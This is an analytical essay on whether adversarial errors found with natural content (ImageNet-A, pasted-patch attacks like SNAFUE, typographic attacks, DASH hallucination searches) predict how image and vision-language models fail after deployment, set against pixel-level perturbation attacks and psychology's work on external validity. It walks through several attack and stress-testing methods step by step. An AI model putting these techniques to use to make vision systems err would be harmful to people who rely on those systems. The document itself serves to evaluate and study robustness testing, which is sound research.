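# Do naturalistic adversarial findings predict the failures AI models meet after deployment?

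## What counts as a naturalistic finding, and what would it mean to predict a failure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or built so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. Some people look for errors by computing tiny changes to a photograph's pixel values, while others search ordinary material such as real photographs, household objects or everyday sentences. Researchers often say that errors found with ordinary material better predict how a system will fail after deployment. This claim is hard to judge as stated because researchers use both "natural" and "predict" in several senses.

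*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a famous case of the computed kind. Adding a pattern of noise too faint for anyone to see changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. In the version reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives an example of the other kind. It examined ResNet18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers searched about 265,000 ordinary pictures automatically and found a set of cats. When they pasted one of these cats into a photograph of an envelope, ResNet18 tended to label the result a carton. They attribute this to a bias in the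 training photographs, presumably that cats often appear in cardboard boxes.

The second error seems much more likely to occur in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that real failures often come from unusual natural features or odd combinations of them, and that computed patterns fall outside that range. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described inputs like the noisy panda as "unlikely to occur naturally", but held that such inputs expose flaws in how a model draws distinctions. Both groups can therefore agree that the envelope error is more natural than the panda error and still disagree about which is more useful for predicting future errors.

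### The invisible noise, defined

Write $x$ for the photograph, as a list of numbers with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier $f$ turns $x$ into a score for every class, and its label is the class with the highest score. A *pixel-level perturbation* is a list of changes $d$, as long as $x$ itself, that meets two conditions:

$$\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max f(x+d) \ne \arg\max f(x).$$

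The first condition keeps the change small. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and $p$ determines which norm is used. With $p=2$, it is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any single value. The researcher sets the limit $\varepsilon$. The second condition means that the label changes, since $\arg\max f(x)$ is the class with the highest score.

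Researchers use norms as a proxy for whether a person would notice a change, as Basart (2021) explains in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*. A common limit is 8/255 with $p=\infty$, which means that no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers settled on this limit because larger changes can alter what a person would say the picture shows. The limit depends on the type of image. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) allows 0.3 for black-and-white handwritten digits, almost ten times as much as the 8/255 he uses for small colour photographs.

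To find a suitable $d$, Goodfellow and colleagues used one line of calculus:

$$d = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal parameters, $y$ for the correct label, and $J$ for the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error. The method then moves every value by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that increases it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so these small changes can add up. In a simple linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they change the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the visible change stays the same.

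Random noise of the same size often has almost no effect, because some of its steps help, some harm, and on average they cancel. This is the main reason to doubt that the panda's noise will ever arise by chance. Scher and Trügler (2022) build a general argument on this difference in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. A computed attack measures the distance to the closest wrong answer. Sensor faults and measurement errors are not aimed at that answer, so the relevant measure for them is the probability that such a disturbance changes the label. The two measures can disagree, even about which of two predictions is less robust.

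The norm also leaves out many common changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting most images sideways by one pixel is a large change in any of these norms, though hardly anyone would see it.

### Three meanings of "natural"

A *naturalistic adversarial finding* is an error that someone found by searching for one, with an input built from natural content such as photographs, real objects or ordinary sentences. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both the pasted cat and an untouched photograph that a researcher picked because a classifier failed on it. These are different achievements, but the difference is easy to miss because the word "natural" is used for three separate properties.

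An input has *natural content* if its parts come from the world rather than from an optimiser. It has *natural arrangement* if those parts actually appeared together that way, in front of a camera or in something a person wrote. A set of inputs shows *selection at natural frequency* if each kind of case appears in it about as often as it does in use.

In the image of the envelope with the cat, only the content is natural. Casper and colleagues scaled each cat to 100 by 100 pixels and pasted it at a random spot in a 256 by 256 image, so it covered about 15 percent of the picture, possibly including the envelope. The result is a composite that no one ever photographed. Its frequency is even less natural, because the search kept only the ten best patches for each pair of classes from all the candidates.

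An experiment with planted errors suggests that arrangement might matter even when the content is real. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to make specific mistakes. Some were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a clownfish that made the classifier answer "albatross". Others were triggered by an object already in the scene, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". The pasted pictures worked on 92 to 98 percent of test images, and the objects in the scene worked on 31 to 43 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers planted the two kinds of error by different procedures and in different amounts. Still, a success rate measured with pasted pictures is not a safe estimate of the effect the same object would have if it were actually in the scene.

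Filtered photographs are more naturalistic than staged ones in that researchers select the scenes without arranging them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 real, unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, gets wrong. For the dragonfly class, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife-sighting website. They removed every picture that ResNet-50 labelled correctly in any of ten crops, and every picture where it gave the correct label more than 15 percent confidence, which left 8,925. To keep the errors varied, they kept at most 15 pictures for each wrong label, which left 1,452. They then chose 80 of these by hand for clarity.

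All 80 photographs show real dragonflies in real places, so content and arrangement are both natural. But they are only about one in a thousand of the photographs the researchers started with, selected because the classifier got them wrong. Another classifier, DenseNet-121, got about 2 percent of ImageNet-A right, whereas classifiers usually get 90 percent or more right on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The 2 percent result does not mean that a dragonfly app will be wrong 98 times in 100.

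In the usual pixel-level test, such as the noisy panda, the attacker adds worst-case noise to a photograph drawn at random from the data, as Gilmer and colleagues describe it. The starting photographs therefore reflect how often each kind of picture occurs in the data. The filtered set uses unaltered pictures but selects them for the worst case, so it does not preserve those frequencies. Which test ranks as more "natural" depends on whether one ranks by frequency or by whether the pictures were altered.

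### Shift, use and failure

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it later receives. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the new images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images for the test. By that definition, ImageNet-A is a natural shift and the pasted cat is a synthetic one, although both are naturalistic findings.

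Shifts also differ in what changes. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates four forms, which a mail-sorting system can illustrate. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers follow the same rule, as when customers start to photograph their envelopes on cluttered kitchen tables. In label shift, cartons might become more common than envelopes. In concept drift, the company might decide that padded envelopes now count as cartons. In adversarial shift, a customer might put a cat in the picture to get the cheaper rate.

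None of this yet tells how often anything happens. For that one needs the *use distribution*: the inputs that a deployed system receives, each with the frequency at which it occurs. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use it to define the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. For digital images, of which there are finitely many, the definition is a sum:

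$$\lambda = \sum_{x} I(x)\, Op(x).$$

$I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise. $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input. A search for failures, whatever its method, finds inputs where $I(x)$ is 1 but gives no information about $Op(x)$.

The missing factor can greatly change how many errors a flaw causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 60 percent of envelopes as cartons when a real cat is in the photograph. If one envelope photograph in 10,000 contains a cat, the flaw causes 6 errors per 100,000 photographs. If the photographs come from people's kitchens and one in 50 contains a cat, the same classifier makes 1,200 such errors. A standard dataset can't supply $Op$ because, as Zhao and colleagues note, people usually balance training data so that every class is well represented.

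A *deployment failure* is an error that a system makes in actual use, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures from unintentional ones. Without an attacker, a rare input stays rare, but an attacker who learns of the envelope trick can use it repeatedly, so the finding itself can change the use distribution. Attackers may not use what researchers find, though. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that the wind sometimes knocks signs down too.

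### What a test might predict

"This test predicts failures in use" can mean at least three things.

The claim of *recurrence* is that the same failure will happen in use. For the envelope, this means that a deployed classifier will someday label a photograph of an envelope beside a real cat as "carton". The claim is plausible but untested, because Casper and colleagues worked on one laboratory network and left deployed systems to future work. It also depends on what counts as the same failure. The exact composite image will never recur. "Envelope plus cat gives carton" might, and "a distracting object gives a wrong label" certainly will, but the latter was already known. A description of the failure can also be wrong. In another of their attacks, which aimed to make one breed of dog pass for another, brown animals, noses and green grass each appeared in several of the chosen patches, and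 the researchers could not tell which of these features affected the classifier's output.

Pixel-level noise is very unlikely to recur without an attacker, for the reason already given about random noise. Even when an attacker adds it, it may not survive long enough to reach the classifier. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) lists JPEG compression, which is routinely used to shrink image files, among the things that can erase a subtle perturbation before the classifier receives the image.

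A claim about *ranking* is that models that do worse on the test will also do worse in use. The envelope result can't support such a claim by itself because it concerns a single network. Testing the claim would require pasting the same cats into the same envelopes for, say, thirty classifiers, then checking which ones made more errors in service. A test can rank models correctly even if the failures it found never recur. Perhaps no cat ever appears in an envelope after deployment, but a classifier that relies heavily on surrounding objects might also mislabel bicycles when children are nearby. Conversely, if all thirty classifiers share the cat error, it may recur every week and still be useless for choosing among them. Pixel-level tests have a better chance of predicting ranking than recurrence, since a weakness to computed noise might accompany other weaknesses even if the noise itself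 never appears in use.

The most demanding claim is about *rate*, meaning how many times the failure will occur per thousand or per million inputs. The envelope experiment measured a rate per pasting, which was the share of images that got the target label with the patch minus the share that got it without. Converting this to a rate per envelope would require knowing how often cats appear beside envelopes, and how a real cat's effect on the label compares with a pasted one's.

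People who defend naturalistic findings seldom say which of these they mean. The envelope is fair evidence for recurrence, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence for the other two.

### The study that would settle it

Psychologists use the term "external validity" for whether a result holds beyond the materials and setting that produced it. For classifiers, we can at least describe a study that would answer this question. Before releasing a large number of models, researchers would run a pixel-level test and a naturalistic test on each one. They would record each test's predictions about which errors will appear, how often, and which models will make more of them. After release, they would draw a random sample of the inputs the models receive, have people determine the right answers, and count the models' errors.

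A test of whether these findings predict failures should include two further comparisons. The first is with ordinary test accuracy. A better model tends to do better on everything, so a hard test can appear to predict errors in use even when it adds no information beyond the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues treat standard accuracy as a confounder for this reason. The second is with the simple forecast that the new model will fail as often as the old one.

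Practical obstacles also make it hard to test whether findings predict failures. Before release, developers repair the errors they find, so forecasts based on those errors no longer hold. They may also hold back the models that test worst, so nobody learns how those models would have done after deployment.

The closest match to this design is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models. The researchers fixed their predictions for 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before they looked at data from its real use, then applied the same automated graders to real conversations. Their main method had the new model continue a representative sample of earlier users' conversations. They compared its forecasts with those from prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had led earlier models to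 misbehave, and with a simple forecast of no change.

Williams and colleagues score three things separately. *Coverage* is whether any important misbehaviour that appeared after release was missing from the list. It is the converse of recurrence and a harder standard, since every failure on a list may recur while most of what goes wrong was never on it. *Direction* is whether each misbehaviour became more or less common than with the previous model, so it ranks two models at a time. *Calibration* is how close the predicted rate came to the real one. The adversarially chosen prompts in the comparison are natural in content and arrangement but unnatural in frequency, like the dragonflies. The study doesn't address the other half of the dispute, because it tested no image classifiers and included no pixel-level test.

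## How are failures found with natural content?

Researchers can look for errors in ordinary material by filtering or composing it. To filter, they run a model on many real photographs and keep the ones it gets wrong. To compose, they combine natural pieces, such as a cat and an envelope, until the model errs. More recent searches for errors in models that answer questions about pictures use elements of both methods. Researchers report some kind of success rate for all of these searches, but what it means depends on the choices they made.

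### Filtering photographs

To build ImageNet-A, the test set with the dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, looking for ones where a mistake would be hard to excuse. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle is much stronger evidence of a fault than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They dropped classes that were rare, such as the snow leopard, that had changed in appearance since 2012, such as the iPod, or that overlapped, such as bees and honeycombs.

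The photographs came from sites such as iNaturalist and the photo-sharing site Flickr, with labels and tags from those sites' users. The researchers avoided search engines because these may rank pictures with a convolutional network, the family of image models that includes ResNet-50. A search engine that did so would tend to return pictures that such networks already handle well, and the pictures they get wrong would not reach the filter.

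The researchers kept a photograph only if two versions of ResNet-50 both failed on it. They had fine-tuned one version on the 200 classes and restricted the other's answers to those classes.

The surviving photographs suggest several causes of error. ResNet-50 labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94 percent confidence, though the picture had no pumpkin or carved face. It labelled a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. It labelled hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds, which often appear beside feeders in photographs. As an alligator swam, the label changed between unrelated classes from one frame to the next. Most of these explanations come from looking at the pictures, but the researchers tested the role of colour in one case and found that changing the colours of a picture labelled "banana" was enough to restore the right label.

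The two filtering networks score zero on ImageNet-A by construction. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, got 2.17 percent right, which means the errors came from the design and the training data rather than from quirks of the two filtering networks. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, reached 6.1 percent, and a ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million labelled images reached 11.4 percent. DeiT-base, a different type of network called a vision transformer, got 28.2 percent right. Other models have scored far higher.

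Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A, but it still classified less than 2 percent of the remaining images correctly. The dataset's 7,500 images therefore seem to reflect many separate errors more than a single repeated flaw.

### The same idea for object detection

Object detectors have a harder job than classifiers because they must draw a box around each object as well as name it. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the filter to detectors. The researchers ran EfficientDet-D7, a strong detector trained on the 80 everyday categories of the COCO dataset, on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with 600 categories. They looked for errors with a confidence score above 0.8, in which the detector either put a box where the labels recorded no object or boxed a real object and gave it the wrong name.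 A box matched a labelled object if the area it shared with the labelled box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The researchers ignored missed objects, which are common in crowded scenes.

This produced 43,860 candidate images. Five people then checked each one, and an image was kept only if most of them agreed that the detector was wrong and that the object was easy to recognise, not blurred, hidden or just a drawing. This left 7,934 images, or 18 percent of the candidates. Some of the rejected images were hard to make out, and in others the label was wrong and the detector was right. Without this check, most images in the test set would not have shown clear detector errors.

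The usual score for detectors is mean average precision, which runs to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, boxes them more tightly and raises fewer false alarms. Lau and colleagues reported these scores on COCO's validation images and on the new set:

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | The same, ignoring objects outside COCO's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
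| Mask RCNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

They concluded that better performance on COCO does not necessarily carry over. However, many of the errors involve objects that COCO has no category for, such as a shark labelled as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock or a moth as an umbrella. A detector should draw no box around these objects. When they are excluded, as in the last column, the weakest detector, Faster RCNN, does about as well as it did on COCO, and the three EfficientDets again lead the table. EfficientDet-D7 beats the smaller D4 on COCO but still trails it here, probably because the photographs were chosen because D7 had failed on them.

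The detector's errors also seem to have a different cause from the classifier's. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed some of ResNet-50's mistakes to backgrounds. When Lau and colleagues replaced the backgrounds behind objects, they found that the detector's labels depended mostly on what was inside the box, especially texture. For example, a shark's fin resembles an aeroplane's tail against any background. An explanation of one system's natural errors may therefore not apply to another's, even when both name objects in photographs.

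### Pasted objects and written labels

A filter can find only combinations that someone has already photographed. A person can test new ones with a *copy/paste attack*, which involves pasting one natural image into another to make a classifier mislabel the result.

People made the early attacks by hand. Casper and colleagues counted nine successful ones on ImageNet classifiers, three from each of three earlier works. The makers used tools that show which visual features push a network towards a label, then found natural objects with those features and tried pasting them into images until something worked. Three of the nine attacks were each developed for a single photograph, so nobody had shown that they would work on other pictures of the same object. Another attempt, to get traffic lights classified as flies, failed.

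A *typographic attack* needs even less equipment. Someone puts a misleading word into the picture, for instance by writing the name of one object on another. This works on some vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. CLIP, a widely used one, learned to match pictures with their captions, and legible words in a picture can pull its answer towards whatever they name. The attacker doesn't have to search for a cue, because the name of the wrong answer is the cue. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited CLIP and two other families of models with tests that included typographic attacks and ImageNet-A, and found that so-called robust versions of CLIP can be more vulnerable to natural adversarial inputs.

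### SNAFUE, stage by stage

Casper and colleagues automated the manual process with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), which produced the cat-in-the-envelope example. Testing every natural picture on every class would take too long, so the method first builds an artificial patch that fools the network, then searches for a natural picture that affects it in a similar way.

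The search starts from a source class, such as "envelope", and a target class, such as "carton". An image generator called BigGAN produces small synthetic patches. An optimiser adjusts the generator's inputs and internal activations until pasting a patch almost anywhere in a photograph of an envelope makes the classifier ResNet18 more likely to label the photograph "carton". A second classifier penalises patches that simply look like cartons. The researchers made 30 patches for each pair of classes and kept the best ten.

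Next they passed these ten and all 265,457 natural patches through ResNet18 and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer. This gives each patch an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises how the network responds to it. They reduced the weight of any number that varied widely among the ten synthetic patches, since such a number was unlikely to be what made them work. To compare a natural patch $u$ with a synthetic patch $v$, they used cosine similarity:

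$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom divides out the lists' overall sizes. The result is close to 1 when the same entries are large in both lists. A value close to 1 means the network responds to the two patches in much the same way, even if a person sees no resemblance.

The researchers kept the 300 natural patches most similar to any of the synthetic ones, leaving out every patch for which "carton" was already among ResNet18's ten most likely labels. They then pasted each patch at random spots into 50 photos of envelopes and kept the ten that most raised the network's confidence in "carton".

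The method reproduced all nine hand-made attacks automatically. Casper and colleagues then paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five that ResNet18 most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected patches. Of these patches, 3,451, or 6.9 percent, had a success rate of at least 50 percent, where the success rate is the increase in the share of source photographs given the target label. Some of the successful patches, like the cats, point to patterns in the training photographs. For example, patches showing young children made the network label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Others seem to come from how the network groups features. Black and white birds pushed it towards "killer whale", and parallel lines towards "spatula".

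As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class, screened them in the same proportion, and found that 10.4 percent reached the 50 percent mark. These patches show the target itself, so if someone pastes a piece of a carton onto an envelope and the network answers "carton", the answer is arguably right. The control shows how hard the 50 percent mark is to reach even for patches that show the target. Pictures of cats and children from the search reached it about two thirds as often.

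The control does not show how much the synthetic patches helped. To measure that, the researchers would have had to draw 300 natural patches at random, screen them down to ten in the same way and compare the results. The 6.9 percent also includes some unsurprising features. In one case, the method got images of hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which the filter against target-class pictures had missed. The reported success rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same 50 photographs to choose the ten patches and to measure their success. The selected patches also did better when the researchers screened more natural patches for each pair, so the success rate depends on effort.

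The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues had undetected pedestrians in mind when they paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects, such as street signs and tow trucks. Only one of 1,000 natural patches reached 50 percent, while synthetic patches usually did. Still, 54 percent of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph. An artificial pattern could fairly reliably push the network's classification of a jersey towards "traffic light", but natural pictures that produced similar activity in the network rarely could. This gap matters to the dispute over prediction because a weakness that is easy to reach with an optimiser may be one that ordinary objects seldom trigger.

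### Searching the web for objects that are not there

These searches now mostly target vision-language models instead of plain classifiers. A common error in these models is reporting an object that is not in the image, and *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for photographs that cause this error. Like SNAFUE, it uses synthetic images to guide its search for real ones, but it does not alter the photographs it finds.

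For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a fire engine, one might be a fire station with red doors. One branch of the method uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other turns them into pictures with an image generator, then adjusts the generator's inputs to make this sum as small as possible:

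$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"})\;-\;\log\big(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big).$$

The first term shrinks as the model under test becomes more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it can see the object. The second shrinks as a separate object detector becomes more confident that the object is absent, so the optimiser cannot make both terms small by drawing the object itself, such as a fire engine.

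Augustin and colleagues used each text or image query to retrieve 20 images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the web. They kept those where the model answered "yes" and the detector found almost no sign of the object. For each remaining image, they retrieved 50 similar ones, removed near-duplicates and repeated the test. This second round distinguishes a single odd photograph from a type of photograph that regularly misleads the model. They then grouped the results by similarity.

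The search found more than 950,000 images, grouped into over 19,000 clusters, in which PaliGemma or one of two versions of LLaVA-NeXT reported an object that wasn't there. PaliGemma reported sausages in pictures of baobab trees, leopards in pictures of beads, and ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in pictures of bare mountains. Several American peaks and ridges are called Ptarmigan, so the model may have been trained on photographs labeled with the name but showing no bird. The models made more of these errors with rare objects than with common ones.

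Since no human labelled the images, the result depends on the detector's accuracy. Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object and found that 5.2 percent did contain it and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous. They also re-examined the 137 apparent false alarms that PaliGemma had produced on POPE, an older test built from COCO photographs, and found that in 25.5 percent the object was present and the label was wrong.

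Whether a DASH finding recurs in use depends on which model people have and how they phrase the question. When Augustin and colleagues rephrased the question in 11 ways, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still wrongly answered "yes" about 80 percent of the time. PaliGemma's average was 72 percent, but it fell to 31 percent for "Is OBJ in the image?", a wording close to one in its training. On the same images, another LLaVA-type model made the error 60 percent of the time, the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B 18 percent and Llama 3.2-VL 11 percent. Some of this variation reflects a general tendency to say yes, since models that made more of these errors also tended to recognise more of the objects that were really there.

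### Searching over questions

Researchers can test a model that answers questions about photographs by searching for questions it gets wrong, without altering the photographs. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 COCO photographs at random and trained a second model, the questioner, to ask about them. They rewarded the questioner when its question was valid, differed from earlier ones and got a wrong answer, and penalized it for invalid questions.

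Before this training, 32 percent of the questioner's valid questions drew wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. Afterwards 48 percent did, or 51 percent if the questioner had first been trained on older collections of hard questions. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the figure rose to 67 percent, because the questioner kept repeating a few types of question that worked. The tested model and the source of the photographs were the same in all four cases, so the failure rates differed only because the search did.

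The search can change which model looks better. With a small questioner, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL failed 45 percent of the time and the 3-billion version 48 percent. With a larger questioner, trained afresh against each model, the 7-billion version failed more often, at 54 percent compared with 51 percent for the 3-billion version. Neither ranking is secure, because the gaps are small and the automatic grader matched human judgments only 75 percent of the time.

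The photographs in this study are as natural as COCO's, but the questions became very different from what people ask. One late example was a question about which traffic light was immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. A wrong answer to that question is a real error, but probably one that few users will meet.

Any search that varies the question or pastes things into the picture risks changing the right answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) controls for this risk. It starts with a picture and question that a model handles correctly, then generates an altered picture and a reworded question. It tests the model on the original pair, on each change alone and on both together. A judging model checks whether the right answer is still the same before it sees and assesses the output. These checks rejected 22.5 percent of the apparent failures that involved both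 changes. The altered pictures come from an image generator, so they are not natural content, but the same controls could be used with a pasted cat to test whether the cat causes the error or whether any object in that spot would.

### Can people foresee these errors?

If people can tell in advance which photographs a machine will get wrong, users might catch many natural errors without searching for them. In *When will AI misclassify?* (*Journal of Vision*), Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested whether ordinary people can do this. They showed participants natural adversarial examples, such as a bird that machines labelled a sundial because of its shadow and a straw beach umbrella that machines labelled a broom.

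In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they could also anticipate which wrong label the machines would assign, which takes more than noticing that a picture is unusual. Those four experiments gave people two options at a time. The fifth showed pictures one by one in a continuous stream, which is closer to how a person might supervise a working system, and people could still anticipate the errors.

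There is some reason for caution about how well people can anticipate a machine's answers. In an earlier study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people synthetic images made to fool a classifier. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images and chose between the machine's label and a random one. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can anticipate the machine's answers. A later reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the full spread of responses instead of a summary figure and found much less agreement between people and machines. That criticism concerns the synthetic images, but both studies used an easy test, since people only had to choose the better of two labels. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, by Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), starts from an earlier finding that people tend to assume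 an AI decides the way they do. In its experiments, people caught more errors when they saw which parts of the picture had influenced the AI, or comparable examples.

DASH allows a rough comparison between guessing failures and searching for them, though a language model made the guesses. Queries based only on the language model's descriptions led to about 7,500 clusters across the three models, and pictures optimised from the same descriptions led to about 11,800. The guesses found expected associations, such as water cannons for a fireboat, while the beads that PaliGemma mistook for leopards came from the optimised pictures. Guessing may therefore work best on errors that resemble human associations, and a person who supervises a system has little protection against other errors.

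### What the success rates count

Finding an error proves that it can happen but doesn't show how often the conditions for it arise. The success rates of these searches don't measure that either.

Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, used an image generator to edit photographs until a model reported an object that was not there. In one example, the method reshaped a banana's stem to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models then reported a knife. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 COCO photographs, or 30 percent. They also ran the two branches of DASH on 118,000 unedited COCO photographs, and together these found 99 images that caused this error, less than 0.1 percent.

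Neither number is a failure rate. The 30 percent is the share of photographs that an optimiser could edit to make a model fail. The smaller figure divides DASH's finds by the whole pool, although DASH examines only the photographs that its queries retrieve. Yazdan Parast and colleagues provide a more useful number. They started with 10,000 photographs that, according to COCO's labels, lacked the object in question but were closely related to it, and discarded 577 (nearly 6 percent) because Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" before any editing. Some of the 577 must be labelling mistakes, judging by the errors that Augustin and colleagues found in COCO, and Yazdan Parast's team had picked scenes where a false "yes" was likely. Still, the figure measures how often a model failed on a defined set of ordinary photographs.

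The making of ImageNet-A produced a similar figure. Both ResNet-50s failed on 8,925 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or about 11 percent. Apart from wrongly labelled pictures, each network's error rate on the full set must be at least that high. A developer whose users photograph dragonflies much as iNaturalist's contributors do could take 11 percent as a rough minimum error rate for such a network.

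## What does psychology say about carrying laboratory results into the world?

Psychologists often study people in laboratories and want to know how people behave elsewhere, so they have argued for more than a century about when results from one setting apply in another. Whether an error rate from iNaturalist's photographs also holds for an app's users is a similar question. This is the problem of *external validity*, which concerns whether a result holds for other subjects, measures, materials and settings. Psychologists have also compared laboratory and field results in more than 200 cases, which gives some idea of how often laboratory findings hold in the field.

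An early dispute over whether laboratory results apply elsewhere concerned experiments on cats by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. He shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes over repeated trials. His critic Wesley Mills objected that nobody could expect a cat in a small enclosure to act naturally. According to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), Thorndike replied that Mills simply called the boxes unnatural, without naming anything concrete that was wrong with them. People who dismiss pixel-level noise as unnatural should likewise explain which difference between the noise and ordinary input would change the result.

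### Sampling situations as well as people

Egon Brunswik, who joined the Berkeley faculty in the late 1930s, proposed a rule for designing experiments that would answer such questions. He accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled their subjects carefully but gave hardly any thought to sampling the situations they put them in. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the example of research on how accurately people judge one another's character. A psychologist would recruit anywhere from 50 to several hundred judges, often have them all judge the same person, and then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general.

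Brunswik's remedy was *representative design*. The investigator defines the situations that a result should cover, then samples from them as a pollster samples voters. Ideally, each variable has the same range and distribution in the sample as in those situations. In Hammond's strict version of the rule, a result extends only to the circumstances or objects sampled.

Adversarial tests often have the opposite imbalance. The search that produced the cat in the envelope covered about 265,000 natural patches but only one network, so as evidence about networks in general it resembles a study with a single subject. Its results also aren't a representative sample of situations, because the search looked for the most harmful patches.

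Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity", and he meant something precise by it. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain it with an observer who guesses a stranger's age from cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. Write $A$ for the person's age, $C$ for one cue and $G$ for the guess. Brunswik's three main quantities are then correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

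$$\text{ecological validity}=r(C,A),\qquad \text{cue utilisation}=r(C,G),\qquad \text{achievement}=r(A,G).$$

A cue's ecological validity therefore depends on the world. Grey hair, for example, has some validity as a cue to age because older people tend to have more of it. Cue utilisation is how much an observer relies on a cue, which may be more or less than its validity warrants.

Brunswik complained that experimenters distort the first of these correlations. In the rat studies of his day, food might always be behind a black door and never behind a white one, so the door's colour correlated perfectly with food. Few cues are that reliable outside the laboratory. In a maze study published in 1939, he made the rewards uncertain and showed that this affected what the rats learned.

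Adversarial filtering can produce the same distortion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hummingbird appears in 100 of 1,000 garden photographs. A feeder appears in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900. The correlation between feeder and hummingbird is 0.56, so the feeder is a fairly good cue, and a classifier that labels a photograph "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder gets 890 right. Filtering out those 890 leaves 90 photographs with a feeder and no bird, and 20 with a bird and no feeder. The correlation is now exactly −1, so any other model that relies on the feeder to detect hummingbirds will do very badly on the filtered set.

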